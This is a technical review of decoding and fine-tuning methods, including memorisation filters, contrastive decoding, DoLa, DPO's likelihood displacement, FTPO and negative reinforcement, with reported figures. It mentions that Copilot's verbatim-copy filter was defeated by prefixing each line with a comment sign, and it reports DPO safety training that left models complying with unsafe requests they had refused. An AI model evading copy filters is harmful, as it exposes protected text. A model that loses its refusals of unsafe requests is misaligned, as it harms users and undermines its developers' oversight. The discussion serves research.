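Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested a method called MemFree decoding. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence that appears in the training data. If so, it masks the token and the model picks another. The sequences are stored in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored sequence but sometimes reports a match for one it doesn't contain. The filter held only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data.

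They tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. It cut the number of training passages that the 6-billion-parameter version reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes.

Ippolito and colleagues report no observable loss of usefulness, but their main evidence is indirect. They calculated what share of the correct answers in standard tests contain a sequence the filter would block. The share was about 1% or less in three question-answering tests, where most answers are shorter than ten tokens, but 89% for summaries of US bills and 87% for those of scientific papers.

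Many of the blocked sequences behind the last two figures were probably false alarms, because the filter had a false-alarm rate of 1%. A 200-token summary contains 191 overlapping ten-token sequences, so it would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing in it had been memorised. In the scientific summaries, the filter blocked 1.4% of all sequences, slightly more than the false-alarm rate. In the bill summaries, it blocked 3%, including the official names of laws.

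Such a filter is most likely to damage factual recall of names and titles. One blocked answer was the film title *The Mating Habits of the Earthbound Human*. The filter lets the model write most of a long title and then masks the tenth token, when no other token would be correct. Raising the minimum length of a blocked sequence would spare more names but also allow longer copies. Ippolito and colleagues also suggest exempting sources that a model may safely copy, such as legal documents.

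*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) proposes a test of whether a model that loses the wording also loses the facts, which a count of blocked answers cannot show. The test uses news articles paired with questions about their content, and books paired with summaries. The model either memorises the protected text through extra training or receives it as reference material. The test measures how closely the output resembles the original, how useful the model remains, and how much the blocking slows it down.

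In many of Ippolito and colleagues' examples, the text stayed fluent because the model barely changed it. The model replaced "and" with "&", altered the punctuation or misspelled a word, then continued the memorised passage. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a similar filter, did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but reproduced all of it when the prompt put a comment sign in front of each line. Small changes like these preserve the meaning of prose, but many of the near-copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers, where changing a single token can make a correct figure wrong.

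## What happens when a weaker model's likely words are penalised?

Contrastive decoding lowers the probability of obvious words without needing a list of them. It runs a small language model, the amateur, beside a large one, the expert, and penalises each token according to its probability under the amateur. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method to reduce repetition and topic drift. Large models have these faults too, but small models have them more often.

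Many tokens that are likely under the amateur model are also likely under the expert, so the penalty often acts as a soft veto on the expert's most likely token. The penalty is designed to change the probability ratios between tokens, whereas a mask leaves the ratios between the remaining tokens unchanged. It relies on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is least reliable for low-probability tokens, where both models make large errors.

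### The penalty and the plausibility rule

At each step, the software does four things:

1. It gets a probability for every token from the expert, p_E(x), and from the amateur, p_A(x).
2. It discards every token whose p_E(x) is less than a fraction α of the expert's highest probability. This is the plausibility rule, and α is usually 0.1.
3. It gives each remaining token the score log p_E(x) − log p_A(x).
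4. It chooses the token with the highest score, or searches several tokens ahead for the sequence with the highest total.

The plausibility rule is the same test as min-p, but it always uses the expert's original probabilities, from before the penalty.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a milder score based on the two models' logits, z_E and z_A:

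score(x) = (1 + β) z_E(x) − β z_A(x)

This multiplies the expert's probability for each token by (p_E/p_A)^β and renormalises. A β of zero removes the penalty, and a very large β gives the same ranking as the original score.

Suppose a text says that a man was born in Hawaii and continues "He was born in". The table gives invented probabilities for three tokens, including some computer jargon that makes no sense here. The last column multiplies p_E by (p_E/p_A)^0.5.

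| Token | Expert | Amateur | Expert ÷ amateur | Milder score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 45% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 1961 | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.63 |
| NetMessage | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 100 | 0.0001 |

With α at 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 4.5% in the expert. This rule excludes "NetMessage", so "1961" is chosen. Without the rule, "NetMessage" has the highest score under the original formula, although the expert assigns it a probability 20,000 times lower than that of "1961". Li and colleagues give a real case with the same nonsense token. The expert assigned it a probability of about three in a billion, but it still got the highest score because its probability in the amateur was nearly 40,000 times lower than in the expert.

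The milder score depends less on the rule because it keeps the expert's probability as a factor. With β at 0.5, "NetMessage" would overtake "1961" only if the expert gave it a probability about four billion times the amateur's.

The rule also protects obvious, correct tokens. After the fragment "unic", both models assign "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its original score is close to zero and many bad tokens would beat it without the rule. The rule leaves "orn" as the only candidate. With α at 0.1, this happens whenever the expert's top token has a probability above about 91%. At other steps, the replacement has at least a tenth of the top token's probability, which limits the added surprisal to 3.3 bits, about the same as XTC's threshold does.

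### Early results

Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B on the openings of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction, using the smallest GPT-2 and OPT models as the amateurs. On average, human raters preferred the contrastive text 2.6 times as often as the top-p text for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

When GPT-2 XL was run without the plausibility rule, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000, and MAUVE, which rates the similarity of generated text to human text from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The diversity score rose to a perfect 1.0, because incoherent text is seldom repetitive. This is strong evidence for the general worry about vetoes. When nothing stops a penalty on likely words from promoting tail tokens, the text becomes incoherent.

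In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), Su and Xu compared contrastive decoding, with the rule in place, with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones. Raters preferred contrastive search in 65% to 69% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 30% to 33%, but MAUVE ranked contrastive decoding higher. Su co-invented contrastive search, so an independent test would be more convincing. The penalty doesn't eliminate repetition, since in one sample contrastive decoding produced several consecutive sentences that began with "The drones would".

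O'Brien and Lewis extended the method to reasoning. They used Meta's 2023 LLaMA models and an amateur with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding.

| Strength of penalty | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
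| β = 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

The plausibility rule never removes the top token, so it cannot change a greedy answer on its own. These gains must therefore come from the penalty. When the model sampled its answers, the rule alone improved single answers but not a majority vote over many of them. The full method improved both.

A stronger amateur, with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, lowered the largest model's score. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) found the same in *DoLa*, where a 7-billion-parameter amateur reduced the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 51.2% to 44.0%. They suspect that when the amateur has some reasoning ability, the penalty falls on good reasoning.

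The method also made factual recall slightly worse. In the 65-billion-parameter model, O'Brien and Lewis found that accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. When they read 100 answers to GSM8K problems, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps and misunderstandings fell from 46 to 41. These counts are small, but a larger test on plain arithmetic also found no benefit. A small model has often learned common facts and simple sums too, which may be why penalising its choices hurts on these tasks.

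### Extrapolating to a larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of why contrastive decoding works and when it should fail. If a token's logit is higher in the expert than in the amateur, it will probably be higher still in an even larger model. Contrastive decoding extrapolates this trend linearly.

Their theorem assumes that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. In O'Brien and Lewis's notation, the contrastive score then equals the logit of a hypothetical model with size

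s_H = s_E × (s_E / s_A)^β

where s_E and s_A are the sizes of the expert and the amateur. For example, if a token has a logit of 2 in a model with 70 million parameters and 4 in one with 7 billion, a hundredfold increase in size adds 2. With β at 1, the score is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, and the formula gives a size of 700 billion parameters, another hundredfold increase. For O'Brien and Lewis's largest model with β at 0.5, the hypothetical model has about 430 billion.

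This explains why a very small amateur works best, since two points far apart give a better estimate of a trend. It also explains why the two models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different data, the method extrapolates the difference in data as well as the difference in size.

But logits may not follow straight lines, and Chang and colleagues suspect they often don't. The theorem also requires an amateur temperature above 1, which corresponds to a finite β in the formula above. Li and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, so the theorem doesn't cover the original experiments.

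### Obvious blindness

Contrastive decoding's straight-line extrapolation fails most clearly when a question is easy. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the clues point to bees, and even a tiny model can answer correctly. The larger model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", a rarer word that fits less well because many invertebrates can't fly. Contrastive decoding ranks "Invertebrates" first, a failure Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness".

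Suppose the expert gives "Bees" 40% and "Invertebrates" 20%, while the amateur gives them 30% and 0.5%. The expert's probability is 1.3 times the amateur's for "Bees" and 40 times the amateur's for "Invertebrates". With β at 0.5, their scores are 0.46 and 1.26, so the worse answer wins. The plausibility rule does not prevent this, because "Invertebrates" has half the probability of "Bees" and the rule requires only a tenth. The error arises because the method treats a token's rise from a very low probability as a sign that it will overtake a token that was already likely.

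Chang and colleagues' alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, also uses models of intermediate size. It fits a curve to each likely token's probability as the models get larger, then estimates the level at which the curve flattens out. By this estimate, "Bees" can be more probable than "Invertebrates". Running every model at each step would be slow, so they retrain the amateur until ordinary subtraction gives roughly the estimated probabilities. Generation then takes no more computation than contrastive decoding.

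They tested the method on several sets of questions. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answers.

| Method | LAMBADA (missing last word) | CommonsenseQA | QASC, question only | QASC, with relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.26 | 8.38 | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| With contrastive decoding | 2.24 | 6.18 | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| With asymptotic probability decoding | 2.13 | 5.88 | 7.77 | 5.02 |
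| Pythia 12B | 2.19 | 8.14 | 7.61 | 4.78 |

The two sets of QASC results fit the theory well. Without the facts, the new method had no advantage over contrastive decoding. Adding the facts made the questions easier, and the new method still improved on the ordinary model, while contrastive decoding barely did.

Accuracy sometimes rose only slightly when perplexity fell. On CommonsenseQA, contrastive decoding cut perplexity by a quarter but raised accuracy only from 65.8% to 67.1%, while the new method reached 68.5%. Chang and colleagues also removed questions whose correct answer was not among the model's top 20 tokens, so we can learn little about hard questions from these results.

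The measure of factuality in longer texts was the share of names missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages. At one common setting, the new method lowered this share from 36.0% under contrastive decoding to 32.3% in OPT-6.7B, and from 40.9% to 40.0% in Pythia 6.9B. But the share of texts with severe repetition roughly doubled, from 2.5% to 5.2% in OPT and from 1.5% to 2.7% in Pythia.

### DoLa

DoLa needs no second model because it uses one of the model's own earlier layers as the amateur. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its final layer normally supplies the logits. DoLa also calculates logits from earlier layers. At each step, it picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's, subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, and applies the plausibility rule. In Chuang and colleagues' example, the wrong answer "Seattle"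 has a similar probability throughout the layers, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely in the later ones.

DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest gain, in the 33-billion-parameter model, came from replying "I have no comment" much less often, which raised its score for informativeness. The share of its answers that were truthful fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

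Replications have been much less favourable. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found an error in how the multiple-choice questions were originally scored. Chuang and colleagues had added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a particular length. The table shows the share of probability that the models gave to true answers.

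| Model | Normal | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, original scoring | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected scoring | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The gain on LLaMA halved. Pythia was the only other model that gained much, and the Qwen models got worse, even though Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model. The four models whose scores changed substantially all ended near 0.5, some by rising and some by falling. DoLa may therefore partly even out the probabilities of true and false answers, which would raise a poor model's score and lower a good one's.

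Da Silva and colleagues offer an explanation. In the models they examined, the probabilities of true and false answers began to rise at the same layer. If an early layer gives both answers almost no probability, subtracting its predictions does little to favour the true one.

The scoring error did not affect Chuang and colleagues' results on written answers, but those gains have not carried over to a newer model either. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven DoLa settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 200 TruthfulQA questions. Greedy decoding gave answers that were both true and informative 61% of the time, compared with 58% to 60% for DoLa. That gap of two to six questions is too small to prove that DoLa did harm, but a 12-point gain would have been easy to see. Sun wrote his own version of DoLa because the official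 code did not support Llama 3.

### More caution instead of more truth

Sun also tested contrastive decoding with two separate models. As he increased the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful answers stayed between 84% and 93% with no trend. He used only 50 questions at most settings, but Chuang and colleagues had found a similar effect. With a 7-billion-parameter amateur, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA replied "I have no comment" to 63% of the questions, up from 38%.

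Their explanation is that the prompt offered this reply as an option, and the larger model was better at following instructions. The penalty magnified that difference along with any difference in knowledge. A contrast with a weaker model amplifies whatever the stronger one does more often, which may not be what the user wants.

Other recent work reports gains from more selective contrasts, so DoLa's failure on newer models doesn't mean that every contrast fails. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) contrasts different sets of worked examples in the prompt and reports average gains of more than 1.5 points on seven language tasks in Llama and Qwen2 models, as well as improvements in chat models. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies the penalty only where the model is uncertain and reports equal or better results on reasoning. *Synthesizing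 Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) generates training data for other models, using a model before post-training as the amateur and the same model after post-training as the expert.

### When the rule does the work

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. Some contrastive methods try to prevent this by running the same model on a noisy copy of the image and using that as the amateur. Without a clear image, the amateur should name objects based on associations learned in training, and the penalty should remove those guesses.

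*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that most of the reported improvement has other causes. On yes-or-no questions about objects, the penalty mainly made models answer "yes" more often. That raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a test where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% on one where the model already answered "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave similar gains.

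With sampling, much of the benefit came from the plausibility rule. In one example, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling answers wrongly about one time in eleven. The rule prevents this error without any help from the penalty, because it excludes "yes" for having less than a tenth of the probability of "no".

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found the same with captions from newer models. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

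| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Noisy-image contrast with the rule | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Rule alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The captions were worse with the contrast than with the rule alone. In LLaVA, the contrast raised the scores of 67% of the named objects that were absent from the image and 61% of those that were present, so it did not single out mistakes. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the penalty with random noise, the error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

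Anyone who compares contrastive decoding with plain sampling can therefore mistake the benefit of discarding the tail for a benefit of the penalty. This problem does not affect O'Brien and Lewis's GSM8K results, because they compared the penalty with greedy decoding.

### Setting a floor under the replacement

The plausibility rule makes it fairly safe to penalise likely words when several continuations are good. The rule has to use the original probabilities, because once a mask has removed some tokens, a poor token could pass just by being no worse than those that remain.

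A stricter rule would not reliably prevent obvious blindness. In the examples above, α would have to exceed 0.5 to exclude "Invertebrates", but that setting would also exclude "1961", the better word in its example, because it has only 44% of the probability of "Hawaii". As α approaches 1, the method turns into greedy decoding and the penalty stops having an effect. The rule identifies implausible tokens using only the expert's probabilities, so it can't detect when a plausible token is wrong.

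The rule also doesn't help when a word must not appear. If "Obama" has a 97% probability after "Barack", no other token reaches a tenth of that, so the rule cancels the penalty and the name stays. That is sensible for improving style, but an operator who has to keep the name out must either accept an implausible token or go back and change "Barack".

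## Where does probability go when an output is trained away?

The effect of training lasts wherever the model runs, but a mask works only when software applies it. A mask scales up the probabilities of all the remaining outputs by the same factor, whereas training redistributes probability unevenly, and some of it can go to an output that nobody meant to encourage.

### A single training step

Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly lowers a measure of error called the loss. Suppose for now that every logit can change independently. The log-probability of an output y is

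log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(x))

If z(y) rises slightly, the first term rises by the same amount and the second by p(y) times as much, so log p(y) rises at a rate of 1 − p(y). If another logit z(x) rises, only the second term changes, and log p(y) falls at a rate of p(x). A step of size λ that lowers log p(y) therefore makes two changes:

- It lowers z(y) by λ(1 − p(y)).
- It raises every other logit z(x) by λp(x).

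Among the remaining outputs, the likely ones gain the most probability. The training step multiplies the odds of one remaining output x over another, w, by exp(λ(p(x) − p(w))), while a mask leaves those odds unchanged. The table shows the effect on three options when λ is 1.

| | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Mask the first | 0% | 75% | 25% |
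| Penalise the first once | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Penalise the first four times | 1% | 93% | 5% |
| Penalise the third once | 71% | 26% | 3% |

In the last row, the penalty applies to the third option, but the second option also loses probability. When a small training step penalises an output y, another output x gains probability only if p(x) is greater than Σp² − p(y), where the sum covers all the outputs. Here the sum is 0.46 and p(y) is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.36, and the second option's probability is only 0.30.

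The sum of the squared probabilities can never exceed the largest probability. If y is the most likely output, the threshold an output's probability must exceed to gain is therefore at or below zero, so every other output gains. The first step of a veto on a likely output acts much like a weak mask.

Once the penalised output is no longer likely, further penalties start to lower the probability of the weaker alternatives. The third option rises to 13% after two steps but falls to 5% after four, half its starting probability. In this simple model, long training therefore reduces the probability in the tail, while a mask increases it.

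### The squeezing effect

Penalising one output also lowers the probability of almost all the others, and the lost probability moves to whichever output was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It is strongest when the penalised output is already improbable and one option dominates. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences in reinforcement learning.

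The logarithm is part of the cause. As p(y) approaches zero, the push on y's logit approaches its maximum, λ, and log p(y) has no lower limit at which training would stop.

An older method, unlikelihood training, uses a penalty that shrinks as the unwanted token becomes less likely. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced it to reduce repetition. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives the loss for an unwanted token c as −log(1 − p(c)), where the unwanted tokens can be all those already in the text except the correct next one. A second version has the model write a continuation and penalises the tokens in repeated phrases. Training then alternates between these penalties and ordinary prediction of real text.

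With this loss, a step lowers the unwanted token's logit by λp(c) instead of λ(1 − p(c)). For the third option in the table, the logit falls by 0.1 instead of 0.9. The reduction is large for a likely token and close to zero for an unlikely one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now train on pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a popular way to do this. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, its loss is

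−log σ(β log(p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − β log(p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)))

Here p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. Each step pushes log p(y⁺) up and log p(y⁻) down equally hard, and both pushes weaken as the gap between them widens.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. Suppose both answers start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The ratio rises from 1 to 50, so the loss falls, even though the preferred answer is half as likely as before. The 14.9 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers outside the pair.

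DPO could not make a preferred answer less likely if logits were independent. For two single-token answers, the upward and downward pushes would cancel on every other token, so the logit of y⁺ would rise, the logit of y⁻ would fall, and the other logits would not change. Longer answers would behave the same way if each prefix had its own logits, because the pushes would cancel wherever the two answers agree, and after they diverge each push would affect only its own branch. When a preferred answer does become less likely, the cause must therefore be that the model uses the same weights for different tokens and prefixes.

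### Why shared weights complicate the picture

A training step on one example also changes the model's predictions for similar ones. In Ren and Sutherland's example, training a small image classifier on a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4.

They then tracked the same kind of influence in six language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate preferred answers, then applied DPO, measuring the probability of many responses throughout. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers and rewordings of them.

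To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's top choice at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This is good evidence of squeezing, although the training was long and the models were small. The top tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

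One counterintuitive remedy that was tested is to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so penalising them causes less squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained the usual way before DPO, and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%.

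Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, weaken the penalty on rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, DPO left the score of a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model unchanged at 84.9%, while their method raised it to 89.6%. They also changed the training before DPO, so the weaker penalty may not account for the whole gain.

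Both results suggest that penalties do the most damage when they fall on outputs that were already improbable, so vetoing a likely output should be less risky.

### When training against "Never" produces "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones.

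They tested the simplest case they could, in which a prompt contained a statement and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the preferred token's average probability before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Training pair | Preferred token | Tokens that gained |
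|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |

The fall in the last row is the largest, but it is harmless because the answer is still yes. The failures occurred when the two tokens had similar meanings.

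A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its hidden state and the token's unembedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two unembeddings have in common cancels out, and the logit rises for any token whose unembedding points in the remaining direction.

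In an invented example, each token has two numbers, the first for negativity and the second for plainness. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), so this direction is less negative and plainer. A step of size 1 in that direction adds 2 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 2 from that of "Never" and leaves that of "No" unchanged. If "No" began at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, they end at about 53%, 46% and 0.4%. "No" is now far more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the model outputs "Yes" almost half the time.

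### Training that made a model refuse less

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they had the model write two answers and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a separate scoring model chose between them. The models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

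The training was meant only to increase refusals, but after DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on requests outside the training set fell by similar amounts. Penalising one refusal in favour of another is much like penalising "Never" in favour of "No".

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred answer, and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

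CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. On a standard set of preference data, groups of pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers' probability, and groups with low scores produced rises. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made DPO raise refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding a loss term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer also prevented the fall in refusal rates, but raised them less. Pairs with two answers of the same type tended to score highest, so simply dropping those pairs would probably remove many of the same examples and may provide much of the benefit of filtering.

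Other researchers object to discarding so much data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently, and reports better results than two earlier changes to the loss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also argue that similar pairs can carry useful information even if DPO is the wrong way to extract it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also keeps the pairs, but weakens the push against the rejected answer by an amount that depends on the current probabilities of both answers.

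In these refusal experiments, the models complied with unsafe requests they had previously refused, rather than producing gibberish. The training had moved probability from one kind of answer they could already write to another, so a check for fluency would have missed the problem.

### Naming the replacements

Training can also specify where the probability should go. Paech and colleagues, whose backtracking sampler removes stock phrases during generation, also developed final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which trains the model to avoid them. Each training example is a text that stops just before a banned phrase would begin, with one rejected next token and several preferred ones. For a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the preferred ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The sampler supplies these examples automatically,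 because it finds a set of plausible alternatives every time it backtracks.

The loss has three parts:

1. It pushes each preferred token's logit above the rejected one's, and stops pushing once the lead reaches a set margin.
2. It lets those logits move freely within a small range and penalises larger changes.
3. It holds all the other logits close to their original values.

The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same training pairs. GPT-5 again scored writing quality out of 100.

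| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of words (original = 100) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 86.4% |

FTPO lowered writing quality by less than 1% at worst. Paech and colleagues report that DPO lowered it by 6 to 15 points, though the scores they list show drops of 5 to 13. DPO also did much worse on long stories, where its score fell from 51.3 to 26.9 with the longest list of patterns. Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the damage to quality but removed fewer patterns. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and FTPO then removed just 66% of the patterns.

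They also tried FTPO without some of its safeguards. The second column of the next table shows how far the average rejected token's logit fell relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

| Version of FTPO | Fall in rejected logit | Patterns removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger limit on logit changes | 1.6 | 56% | 69.7 |
| Standard | 3.7 | 85% | 67.9 |
| No limit on preferred and rejected logits | 5.1 | 95% | 39.7 |
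| Margin too large to stop the push | 6.7 | 98% | 19.6 |

The last 13 points of suppression lowered quality by 48 points. A fall of 3.7 already divides a token's odds by about 40, which is enough to make most clichés rare. Four settings are too few to establish a general rule, and the versions differ in more than the strength of suppression. But the results suggest that much of the damage comes from continuing to penalise a token after it has stopped being a problem, which is also consistent with the squeezing effect.

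### Learning from wrong answers

In reinforcement learning on maths, a program checks the model's answers, and training makes correct ones more likely and wrong ones less likely. To separate these effects, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a standard method that uses both kinds of answer and compares each answer with the model's others to the same question.

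| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalties alone produced almost all of GRPO's improvement on single attempts at MATH. They also preserved the model's ability to find rarer solutions, while training on correct answers reduced it. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to only a few problems, but the MATH results are strong evidence that pushing a model away from likely outputs can make it more accurate.

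The single-step formula helps explain why. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, so the penalties usually fall on likely tokens, and their probability goes to the next most likely ones. In a model that already knows a lot of maths, those are often right. Zhu and colleagues' loss also uses the probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every change by p(y) and so makes penalties on unlikely tokens very small. They point out that the method refines what a model already knows and adds little new knowledge. The method would probably work less well on a subject where the model's second choice is no better than its first.

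The squeezing effect describes a single training step, and a whole run may go differently. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the answers a model gave at the end of training and checked whether each earlier penalty had moved the model towards them. When they trained with penalties alone, the penalties consistently moved the model towards its final answers. Under GRPO, the penalties mostly moved it away from them, which may have kept it exploring alternatives. In DPO, the early penalties also moved the model away from its final answers on new but related prompts, yet removing those penalties lowered its win rate. A penalty can therefore be a useful restraint even when it moves the model away from its final answers.

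### Near misses

Researchers disagree about using nearly right answers as negative examples. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions taught a model more than obviously wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to use as negative examples. Razin and colleagues' results, however, suggest that pairing a correct answer with a nearly right one is the most dangerous kind of pairing.

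Both can be true, because a near miss consists mostly of correct steps. The token where it goes wrong is very informative, but a method that penalises the whole answer also penalises the correct steps before it.

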